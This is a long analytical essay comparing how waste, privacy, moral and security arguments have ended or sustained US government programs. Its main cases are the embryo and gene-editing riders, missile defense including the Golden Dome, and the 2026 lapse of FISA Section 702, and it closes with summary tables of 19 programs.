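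NIH justified the pause by citing falling demand and better technology, and hardly mentioned the moral status of embryos, which fits the pattern Mucciaroni described. Groups that welcomed the pause raised the moral objection more directly. Scholars at EPPC (2026), a conservative research center in Washington, wrote of "embryo-destructive research", but they also argued that ethically acceptable stem cells had produced better treatments. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reported that the international society of stem cell scientists, which has almost 5,000 members, asked NIH to lift the pause and warned that it could disrupt clinical research. Congress had not voted on the pause, so a later administration could reverse it as easily as Obama reversed Bush's policy.

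### The ban on editing embryos

In April 2015 scientists in China reported that they had altered the genes of human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December Congress added a rider to the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rider covers any research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an embryo to carry a genetic change that its descendants would inherit.

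A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and can usually begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The editing rider bars the FDA from spending money to receive an application involving edited embryos and prevents any such application from taking effect, so the 30-day period never begins. Dickey-Wicker restricts only scientists who want federal money, but the editing rider also stops a company using its own funds from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rider does not stop laboratory work. In 2017 a team in Oregon edited embryos with private money and did not implant them.

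The rider nearly disappeared in 2019. Sanford Bishop, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on the FDA's budget, left it out of his bill. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, complained that the rider made the FDA refuse every application without considering the merits. But only months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. When Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, moved to restore the ban, Bishop and Lowey accepted it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that Bishop had been torn but came to see the ban as a safeguard until the committees that write permanent health law dealt with the question. Those committees have still not replaced it.

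The ban on making gene-edited babies is in Section 734 of the spending bill that the House passed on June 4, 2026, but that bill has not become law (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The FDA is funded until December 11 by a stopgap law (Roll Call, 2026, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*). Stopgap laws generally carry over the previous year's conditions, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) confirmed in late September that the ban still applied.

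### Why the riders last

Riders expire every year, but appropriators usually begin with the previous year's text, so somebody has to delete a rider on purpose, and its supporters watch for that. The Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, the ERLC, goes through the spending bills provision by provision. Its *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) recorded that both the House and the Senate had kept Dickey-Wicker, the embryo rider, and listed it with three other riders the ERLC regards as anti-abortion protections. A Democrat who wanted to remove Dickey-Wicker would start a fight with the anti-abortion movement for the sake of a small amount of research.

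The riders also have supporters in influential positions in Congress. Aderholt, who rescued the editing ban in 2019, reported the House's health spending bill in 2025 (Congress, *H.R. 5304*, 2025). He could succeed without winning a national argument about embryos, as long as colleagues who cared about other parts of a very large bill left one paragraph alone.

Hatfield and his allies also had an annual bill to amend, but they had no comparable organization in Congress. Their support depended on continued newspaper coverage, and it fell once Carter had deferred the neutron bomb. The Policy Analysis Market was cancelled in 2003 after a public outcry, but by 2011 the intelligence agencies' research office was funding new prediction markets on world events, and no similar scandal followed. Public shock can end a program once, but keeping it from returning requires people who are still paying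 attention when an official tries the idea again.

The editing ban may also have lasted because, until recently, almost nobody wanted to break it, but that is changing. Undark (2026) described three startups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies. One of them closed in March 2026, and its co-founder, Cathy Tie, started another, Origin Genomics, which aims to correct genes that cause disease. Michigan Public reported that when she announced her first company in August 2025, some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment might loosen the rules.

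Tie argues, as stem-cell advocates did, that preventing a terrible disease is a moral duty too. Those advocates had patient groups in every state and Republican senators on their side, and they still needed a change of president to win. Tie has been looking for a way around Congress. She hopes to rely on state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026).

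## When does the security argument keep a program alive?

The security argument has protected American missile defense for more than forty years, despite failed tests and cost estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also carried Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, through every renewal from 2012 to 2024. But Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, and some of its strongest supporters helped block the renewal. The two programs had different kinds of support, and opponents of Section 702 found an opening that critics of missile defense have never had.

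### Calling something a threat to survival

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of the security argument. In what the book calls securitization, a speaker, usually an official, publicly presents something as a threat to the survival of the state, or of something else the audience values, and claims that the danger justifies steps that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real.

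Accepting the security argument changes what people think they can trade. Legislators arguing over a highway will compare its price with other uses of the money and swap votes over it. If they believe the country's survival depends on a program, the comparison seems pointless, because every other use of the money also depends on the country surviving. Opponents of AI regulation argue similarly when they warn that any limits would let China win.

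Buzan and his coauthors explain that when a threat lasts, governments build permanent agencies around it, and officials can then claim priority just by saying "defense" or, in the Netherlands, "dikes". American officials, for example, don't need to declare an emergency each time the Pentagon's budget comes up. This fits Congress only partly, because members still bargain over security programs they have accepted. They argue about the amount, the conditions and whose district gets the work, but rarely about whether to have the program at all.

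The theory can also become circular. If we infer from a program's survival that legislators accepted the threat, we can't then use their acceptance to explain its survival. We need separate evidence of acceptance, such as members funding a program they say they lack the information to judge. We also need to look at the practical supports these programs tend to have, since those supports might keep a program going even if few people believed the speeches about the threat.

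Fear of blame is the easiest of these to see in the votes. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Members who vote to end a security program shortly before an attack will be blamed for it at the next election, but they will probably never be blamed for keeping a useless one.

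A terrorist attack in 2016 moved House votes toward allowing warrantless searches of surveillance records. In June 2014 the House had voted 293 to 123 to bar agencies from spending money on warrantless searches for Americans in Section 702 records. It did so again in June 2015, by 255 to 174, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final law both times. On June 12, 2016, a gunman who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Four days later the House rejected much the same amendment, 222 to 198. Opponents said the amendment would have kept investigators from checking the gunman's foreign contacts, so some members may have changed their minds about the policy and not merely feared the voters.

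Secrecy helps keep a program alive because officials can choose which successes to describe, and outsiders often cannot check their claims until years later. This happened with the 54 terrorist plots that officials at first linked to the NSA's surveillance programs.

Contracts give members of Congress a reason to support a weapon even if they doubt the threat, but contracts are not always enough to save it. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but its manufacturer had suppliers in nearly every state, and President Reagan revived it four years later. The F-22 fighter had suppliers in more than 40 states, yet the Senate voted 58 to 40 in July 2009 to stop buying it. President Obama had threatened a veto, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had said the country did not need more of the planes, so members who wanted to keep buying them had to dispute his judgment on defense.

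### Missile defense, from Star Wars to the Golden Dome

Congress has ended a missile defense system once. The Army's Safeguard system in North Dakota, which cost about $6 billion, was fully ready on October 1, 1975, and the House voted the next day to shut it down. By then the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each missile, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow had left the United States with a single site and 100 interceptors, too few to stop a serious attack. The treaty also offered another way to stay safe, because each side remained vulnerable and so had less reason to build more missiles.

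On March 23, 1983, Reagan rejected that idea on television and asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Senator Edward Kennedy attacked the plan the next day as a "Star Wars" scheme, and the nickname stuck. The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1984 to study lasers and interceptors, many of them in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

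Critics doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative could work. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, told Congress's technology advisers in 1984 that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to guide policy. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least a decade of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles.

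The objection about cost was that an attacker can respond to a missile defense by building more missiles or adding decoys, which forces the defender to build more interceptors. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in 1985 that the United States should deploy a defense only if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles needed to overwhelm it. Congress wrote a version of this test into law that year.

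Congress also gave the program much less money than Reagan wanted. He asked for $3.7 billion for fiscal year 1986 and got about $2.8 billion, and the next year he asked for $4.8 billion and got about $3.2 billion. In 1987 legislators barred tests that would violate the 1972 treaty as traditionally interpreted. Yet funding rose from $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988. Proposals to shrink the program to basic research lost heavily. Members with doubts could instead vote for a smaller increase, which was easy to defend to voters because it looked neither wasteful nor weak.

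The end of the Cold War should have endangered the program, because it removed the threat of the Soviet attack that the defense was meant to stop. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the work toward small or accidental launches. In the same weeks, Americans watched on television as Patriot missiles were fired at Iraqi Scuds. The Army first reported near-total success, and the next budget raised missile defense funding by about 40 percent. The Army later cut its estimate sharply, and some outside analysts concluded that the Patriots had hit almost none of the Scuds.

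The program has since changed its name, its enemy and its size. The sums here are approximate and in the dollars of the time.

| Period | Office or plan | Attack it was meant to stop | Yearly funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | Strategic Defense Initiative | Thousands of Soviet warheads, then a small or accidental launch | $1.4 billion (1985) to $4.1 billion (1992) |
| 1993–2002 | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | Short-range missiles in regional wars, then a few long-range ones from a hostile state | $2.8 billion (1994) to $4.8 billion (2001) |
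| 2002 onward | Missile Defense Agency | Missiles from North Korea or Iran | $7.8 billion (2002) to about $10 billion (early 2020s) |
| 2025 onward | Golden Dome | Missiles and other aerial attacks from any rival, including China and Russia | About $24 billion at once in 2025, then $13.4 billion for 2026 |

When Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the office in 1993, he announced the end of the Star Wars era. Funding fell by about a quarter the next year, but most of the staff stayed and worked on shorter-range defenses. The program fared much better than the Super Collider, which Congress canceled in the autumn of 1993.

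Arguments about cost still stopped some proposals. In 1996 House Republicans had a bill that would have required a national missile defense by 2003. Their leaders withdrew it from the floor after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could cost between $31 billion and $60 billion by 2010.

Two years later a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to. On August 31, 1998, North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. Nine days later a bill to deploy a national missile defense still fell one vote short of the 60 it needed, by 59 to 41, the same vote as in May. The Senate passed a new version by 97 to 3 the following March, after President Clinton had put deployment money in his budget and the sponsors had accepted amendments that kept the program subject to yearly funding and endorsed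 further arms reductions with Russia. The new threat probably pushed Clinton, and he brought the Democrats with him.

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty in 2002 and exempted the Missile Defense Agency from many of the Pentagon's normal purchasing rules. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. Interceptors of this type have hit their targets in a little more than half of their tests, most of which the agency scripted in advance.

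Arguments about waste did end individual weapons. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on a laser mounted in a Boeing 747 before it gave up, and in 2019 it cancelled a new interceptor warhead after spending more than $1 billion. Gates said he knew nobody in his department who thought the laser should ever be deployed. Neither failure hurt the agency's budget much. As with the virtual fence on the Mexican border, critics could show that one design did not work, but they did not persuade anyone to give up the goal behind it.

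President Trump ordered the plan now called the Golden Dome in January 2025. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. Like Reagan's plan, it includes interceptors in space, which are expensive because a defender needs so many of them. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so nearly all the interceptors are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. Todd Harrison of the conservative American Enterprise Institute calculated that a defender would need about 950 in orbit to keep one within reach of a single launch, and about 9,500 to stop ten missiles launched together. The satellites also fall out of orbit after a few years and need replacing.

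The shield seems to do very badly on Nitze's test, because the defender has to add 950 interceptors for each missile an attacker adds. The defender could keep up only if interceptors were extraordinarily cheap. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two North Korean missiles. Harrison's estimates for the whole shield ranged from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on how many missiles it had to stop and whose they were. The general in charge raised the official figure to $185 billion in March 2026. The estimates vary so widely partly because the government had not said publicly what the system must be able to do.

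Congress included about $24 billion for the Golden Dome in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which passed without Democratic votes. California Insider reported that Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee promoted that December's defense policy bill as support for the Golden Dome. The spending law for fiscal year 2026 added $13.4 billion, even though the appropriators complained that the Pentagon had not given them enough detail to oversee the program. Approving the money without that detail is fairly good evidence of securitization, since the committees that cut Reagan's missile defense requests by a quarter or a third at least had a plan to judge.

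### Section 702 before 2026

Section 702 has no comparable network of contractors, so its survival must depend more on secrecy and fear of blame. The program grew out of a scandal in December 2005, when The New York Times revealed that President George W. Bush had let the NSA intercept some international communications without warrants. Congress responded in 2007 with a temporary law and in 2008 with Section 702, which made much of this surveillance legal and gave a court a role in it.

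The court approved the rules for surveillance rather than each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification that set out how agencies would choose targets and how they would handle and search what they collected. The court could approve these rules for up to a year, and the government could then order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners overseas, including messages Americans sent them. FBI agents could search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

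Most of the fight has been over those searches. A court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper FBI searches, including some for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Reformers want a warrant requirement. Officials answer that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that agents often can't show a judge probable cause early in an investigation.

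| Date | Chamber | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2008 | House | Create Section 702 | 293 | 129 |
| July 9, 2008 | Senate | Create Section 702 | 69 | 28 |
| September 12, 2012 | House | Renew for five years | 301 | 118 |
| December 28, 2012 | Senate | Renew for five years | 73 | 23 |
| January 11, 2018 | House | Renew for six years | 256 | 164 |
| January 18, 2018 | Senate | Renew for six years | 65 | 34 |
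| April 12, 2024 | House | Add a warrant requirement | 212 | 212 |
| April 12, 2024 | House | Renew for two years | 273 | 147 |
| April 20, 2024 | Senate | Renew for two years | 60 | 34 |
| April 29, 2026 | House | Renew for three years | 235 | 191 |
| April 30, 2026 | House | Extend for 45 days | 261 | 111 |
| June 5, 2026 | Senate | Take up a long-term renewal | 47 | 52 |
| June 11, 2026 | House | Extend until early July | 198 | 218 |

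House support fell from 72 percent in 2012 to 61 percent in 2018, after the Snowden leaks, but the privacy bloc was still too small to win. Justin Amash, who had nearly ended the telephone records program in 2013, offered a stricter version of the bill in 2018 that required warrants, and it lost 183 to 233.

In 2024 reformers fell one vote short of adding a warrant requirement to FISA. The House split 212 to 212 on the amendment, and under House rules a tied amendment fails (Del Valle, *House votes to reauthorize FISA, without the warrant requirement amendment*). Supporters included 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats. Many of those Republicans resented the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, and Trump, who was running for president again, had told them on social media to "KILL FISA". To win enough of them over, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two, so that Trump could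 shape the next one if he won.

Deadlines had helped the program's defenders until then. In December 2023 Congress extended the power for four months through the annual defense bill. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, warned that without the extension the power "completely goes away on January 1", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. But the court had already approved the program until April 2024, so collection would probably have continued for several months. Few members seem to have been willing to risk letting the power lapse.

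### How the votes ran out

After Trump returned to office, some politicians switched sides in the argument over the US spy law. In December 2025 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, was still telling reporters that a warrant requirement was important, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025). A few months later the administration asked for an 18-month renewal without changes, and Roll Call described Jordan as a leading voice for it.

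Enough other Republicans held out to defeat both that bill and a five-year version in April. Congress then extended the power for about two weeks. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who had led the fight against Total Information Awareness, did not object, though he could have. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026), House Republicans who had blocked the longer bills asked him to let the short extension through because it would help them negotiate. He said that "expiration makes reform less likely".

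On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that 42 Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans voted against it. To attract conservatives, House leaders had attached a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Supporters of the ban said such a currency would let the government watch people's purchases. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had already said that such a ban was "not happening". The ban helped to sink the bill, which also lacked the privacy measure most reformers wanted.

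Congress instead extended the program for another 45 days. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden asked in return for the release, within 15 days, of a secret opinion that the surveillance court had issued in March. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the administration to request the release. As of June 22, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the opinion had been published, so members voted on the program in June without what would have been the most recent public account of how it was working.

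By early June a deal seemed possible. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a three-year extension, and there was hope that Mark Warner of Virginia, the committee's senior Democrat, would back it. Then, on June 2, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte, who ran the federal agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had no background in intelligence and had referred some of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud.

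Democrats said they would let the program lapse. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the renewal. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) lists seven Republicans who voted no and one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who voted yes. Hours earlier, Warner had tried to bar the heads of other agencies from also serving as intelligence director, but lost on a 49 to 49 tie. The seven Republicans had a different complaint. One of them, Mike Lee of Utah, wrote "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

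Six days later the House rejected an unchanged extension by a vote of 198 to 218. The extension would have lasted only until early July, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted for the bill and 19 Republicans voted against it.

Between the April 29 vote and this one, Democratic support fell from 42 votes to seven, while support from everyone else barely changed, from 193 to 191. If Democrats had voted as they did in April, the extension would have passed by about 233 to 183. It would also have passed, by 217 to 199, if the 19 Republicans had voted for it. The two groups formed a blocking coalition, meaning that together they could stop the bill without agreeing on what should replace it.

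The comparison is imperfect because the April bill contained some reforms and the currency ban, while the June bill was a short patch. Also, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called the June vote a show because Republican leaders expected to lose it, so some members may have voted more freely than they would have on a close vote. But the June bill asked for less than the April bill, and the House had approved a 45-day patch by 150 votes on April 30. Pulte seems to be the only likely reason that an extension of a few weeks lost so much support.

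In April, before Pulte's appointment, the Washington news site NOTUS reported that most Democrats already opposed a renewal without reforms because they distrusted Trump's hold on the intelligence agencies. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, objected that the proposed safeguards relied on the administration to report its own violations. Pulte's appointment led the remaining few dozen Democrats, who had supported the program for years, to join the opposition.

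Republican leaders kept making the security case. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026) cites as evidence that the government targeted 349,823 foreigners under the program in 2025, and that the program helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria and find the leader of al-Qaeda. The World Cup was beginning and the country's 250th anniversary was three weeks away, which made an attack easier to imagine.

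Nearly all of this evidence supports spying on foreigners, which the warrant proposal would not have restricted. Only one success on the list, about American hostages abroad, mentions searches for Americans. The leaders also noted that the FBI ran fewer than 8,000 such searches in 2025, down from more than 57,000 in 2023, and that reviewers found about 99 percent of them compliant. These numbers are evidence against widespread abuse, but they also make a warrant requirement look less burdensome, since 8,000 searches a year is about 22 a day.

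### A lapse that changed little

Section 702 expired at the end of June 12, the first time it had ever lapsed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). The temporary law that preceded it had also run out, in February 2008, during a dispute over protecting telephone companies from lawsuits.

The spying continued because of a clause in the 2008 law. The Congressional Research Service explains that any order, authorization or directive in force when the power ends lasts until its own expiry date. A directive is the government's instruction to a company to hand over communications. Companies also keep their legal protection against customers' lawsuits while the directive lasts, which addressed a concern that Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had raised on the day of the vote.

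A company could still refuse and go to court. In 2008 one company resisted orders issued under a temporary law that had expired, and the surveillance court ruled that the orders still applied and that it could enforce them. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that companies could face fines of $250,000 a day, and that the court had 30 days to resolve such a challenge. But Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that no court had tested whether Section 702 collection could continue after the law expired, and asked why Congress would "roll the dice" on a matter of life and death.

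The clause probably affected the vote as well as its consequences. Jordan predicted that the program would continue. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove. Members who had read the law knew that the program would keep operating that month even if they voted no in June. This made warnings about an imminent attack much easier to resist, so the fear of blame that had helped past renewals was unusually weak.

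The security argument will get stronger as March 17, 2027, approaches. After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance court has been approving only a few hundred such orders a year. Covering every foreigner targeted in 2025 would take more than 950 applications a day. Some of the collection might continue in another form. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 6 urging him to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. If that happened, it would be another case of migration, with less court supervision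 than under the law it replaced.

### The attempt to renew it before the new Congress

Hours after the House vote, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent intelligence director. Pulte would serve only briefly. This gave Democrats much of what they had asked for, but the program stayed expired through the summer and the autumn campaign.

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the program's supporters in both parties tried to renew it before the new Congress convened. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, as Congress had done in 2023. Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted it finished before January because any law passed early in 2027 would be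 "a very different 702". Warner, the Virginia senator who had denounced Pulte in June, also pushed for renewal.

Wyden refused to support renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. In April, he had thought that letting the law expire would hurt the cause. The election explains most of this change, since reformers could now expect better terms by waiting. Twenty-seven groups, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute said that day that any renewal should also stop the government from buying Americans' information from data brokers.

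By December 7 the renewal had not passed. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) listed it as one possible item in a huge package the Senate was preparing, along with the defense bill, a farm bill and money to keep the government open after December 11. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate spending bill, and the conservative House Freedom Caucus called the Senate's package "a mess". The security argument had not been enough to pass the renewal by itself, so the renewal again depended on a must-pass bill, but this time that bill was in trouble for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

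### Privacy against distrust

Privacy concerns and distrust of officials are easy to confuse, because both lead people to say that the government might misuse its records. One test is whether the objection would disappear if somebody else ran the agency. Warner's and Himes's objections mostly did, and they went back to seeking renewal within months, while Wyden's and Lee's did not. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation stresses in an article on Techdirt, a technology policy site, that his group had asked for the same reforms when people with intelligence experience were in charge.

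Distrust changed votes faster than the privacy argument did. The privacy bloc had won House votes against warrantless searches in 2014 and 2015 and tied one in 2024, but Congress still renewed the surveillance power in 2018 and 2024. Pulte's appointment reduced Democratic support for renewal by 35 votes in six weeks. But Jordan's distrust seems to have faded once his own party held the presidency, and the Democrats' distrust may fade too if they win it back.

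Distrust of the person in charge also worked better against the security argument than privacy objections do. Privacy advocates usually have to argue that a surveillance program is less useful than officials say, or that its benefits are not worth the intrusion, and officials hold most of the evidence. Someone who distrusts the person in charge can accept everything officials say about the program's power, and those claims strengthen the objection because a more powerful tool sounds more dangerous in the wrong hands. Himes compared giving Pulte access to Americans' communications to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Senators who praised Section 702 in May could therefore block it in June without contradicting themselves.

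No one has used this argument successfully against missile defense, because a president cannot use interceptors to spy on political opponents. Opponents of weapons programs have succeeded when someone with authority over security policy made a competing judgment about what security required. The 1972 treaty undercut Safeguard, Defense Secretary Gates withdrew the case for the F-22, and Nixon decided that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. Physicists and budget analysts side with critics of the Golden Dome, but no defense secretary does.

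Distrust was not the only cause of the lapse. The House would have passed the extension despite Pulte without the 19 Republicans, most of whom presumably shared the warrant complaint, and there would have been no vote in 2026 if the 2024 holdouts had not demanded a two-year sunset. The privacy bloc had created the deadline and held its position until others had a reason to join it. Whether the bloc gets a warrant requirement depends on how many of the Democrats who left in June, and have since begun to return, will insist on one before March 17.

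## Which frame has moved legislators most reliably?

The answer depends on what "reliably" means. Opponents who called a program wasteful have the best record of winning recorded votes to end it, but they needed years. Moral objections worked fastest, and Congress still renews two of the bans that resulted. Opponents who raised privacy concerns nearly always got the original program changed or withdrawn, but agencies often resumed the work in another form.

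The table compares 19 programs from the earlier sections. The main attack is the argument opponents pressed hardest, and the time runs roughly from the start of organized opposition to the decision. "None" means no other argument played a comparable part, though people usually made other arguments too.

| Program | Main attack | Other attack | Main defense | Outcome | Time | Ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
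| Supersonic airliner | Waste | Noise, ozone | Jobs, prestige | Terminated, 1971 | 4 years | Still ended |
| Safeguard missile defense | Waste | Security (arms treaty) | Security | Terminated, 1975 | 6 years | New missile defense program |
| Clinch River reactor | Waste | Security (plutonium) | Energy, jobs | Terminated, 1983 | 6 years | Still ended |
| Missile defense since 1983 | Waste | Security (arms treaty) | Security | Sustained, with cuts | Over 40 years | Renamed and running |
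| Space station | Waste | None | Jobs, foreign partners | Sustained, redesigned | 2 years | In orbit |
| Super Collider | Waste | None | Science, jobs | Terminated, 1993 | 4 years | Still ended |
| SBInet border fence | Waste | None | Security | Migrated, 2011 | 4 years | Other towers in use |
| National Data Center | Privacy | None | Efficiency | Dropped, 1968 | 2 years | Agencies matching files |
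| Clipper chip | Privacy | Lost sales | Security | Dropped by 1996 | 3 years | NSA seeking access in secret |
| Total Information Awareness | Privacy | Morality | Security | Migrated, 2003 | 10 months | Research moved to intelligence agencies |
| CAPPS II passenger screening | Privacy | Waste | Security | Migrated, 2004 | 18 months | Successor rating passengers by risk |
| British identity cards | Privacy | Waste | Security | Terminated, 2010 | 5 years | Still ended |
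| Bulk telephone records | Privacy | Waste | Security | Conditioned, 2015 | 2 years | Still ended |
| Section 702 | Privacy | Distrust of officials | Security | Lapsed, 2026 | 13 years | Too early to say |
| Biological weapons | Morality | Security | Security | Terminated, 1969 | 20 months | Still ended |
| Neutron bomb | Morality | Security | Security | Deferred, 1978, then built | 10 months | In storage |
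| Embryo research funding | Morality | None | Cures | Barred, 1996 | 1 year | Barred, except stem-cell lines |
| Policy Analysis Market | Morality | Waste | Security | Terminated, 2003 | 1 day | Similar markets running |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos | Morality | None | Cures | Barred, 2015 | 8 months | Still barred |

### Four ways to measure success

Opponents stopped 15 of these 19 programs in their original form, though not all of those victories lasted. The count includes the bulk telephone records program, because a different, narrower program replaced it. It excludes Section 702, because the government still collects data under it.

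| Main attack | Programs | Original program stopped | Median time to stop it | Work still stopped ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | 7 | 5 | 4 years | 3 |
| Privacy | 7 | 6 | 2 years | 2 |
| Morality | 5 | 4 | 10 months | 3 |

Privacy arguments have the highest success rate at stopping the original program, but the lowest at keeping the work stopped. Their lead on the first measure is too small to mean much, since one more defeat would put privacy campaigners level with the opponents of waste.

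The gap in speed is wider. The slowest success for a moral argument, against biological weapons, took 20 months, while every success against waste took about four years or more. Part of the reason is that critics of waste mostly faced large projects that already had contractors and workers, whereas the Policy Analysis Market and the editing of embryos for pregnancy had hardly begun. The biological weapons program was well established, but President Nixon could end it by himself.

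Critics of waste may also have had to wait for events. Berry and colleagues describe the political scientist John Kingdon's view that policymakers keep a favorite proposal ready for years until a "window" opens for it. The deficit opened such a window for the Super Collider's critics, who had been making much the same case since 1989.

Few programs faced a separate recorded vote. Opponents who argued that a program was wasteful secured the most such votes. They won 66 percent of the House vote against the Super Collider in October 1993 and 58 percent of the Senate vote against Clinch River, though they had lost several earlier votes on each. Neither chamber held a separate recorded vote on ending the National Data Center, the Clipper chip, Total Information Awareness or CAPPS II.

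Privacy campaigners did best when they offered the government something in exchange. Justin Amash's amendment to cut off money for bulk collection of telephone records won 49 percent of the House vote in 2013. Two years later, 79 percent voted for a law that ended bulk collection but kept a way for the government to get the records. That was the largest majority against any program in the table, counting only bills that dealt mainly with the program. The programs' least demanding opponents wrote the bill.

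Opponents with moral objections have a poor record in direct votes. They came within one vote of stopping the neutron bomb in the Senate, but only 27 percent of the House supported a ban that September. In 2005, 55 percent of the House voted to loosen President Bush's limits on stem-cell research, and only his veto preserved them. Both embryo bans became law as parts of large spending bills.

Waste seems to be the argument that most reliably persuades a majority of legislators to vote against an existing program. But in six of the 15 successes, executive branch officials dropped the program without a vote to end it. They may have done so because they feared Congress, as with CAPPS II, or because of what they judged the country needed, as with biological weapons.

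Defenders' arguments for a program predict how long it stayed stopped better than opponents' arguments against it. Defenders justified 12 programs mainly on security grounds. Opponents stopped nine of those, but only three stayed stopped for ten years: biological weapons, British identity cards and bulk collection of telephone records. Opponents stopped six of the seven programs defended on other grounds, and five stayed stopped that long. Officials who still believe in a threat have a reason to revive a security program, whereas few people in government still needed a supersonic airliner.

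Privacy victories may look so fragile because programs attacked on privacy grounds more often had security defenses. Six of the seven programs that opponents attacked mainly over privacy had such defenses, compared with three of the seven they attacked as wasteful. Critics of waste might have done just as badly if more of the programs they opposed had been defended on security grounds.

### Does a second argument help?

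Of the 19 programs, opponents stopped ten of the 13 they fought with more than one important argument and five of the six they fought with a single main argument. On these numbers, adding an argument did not improve the odds of stopping a program.

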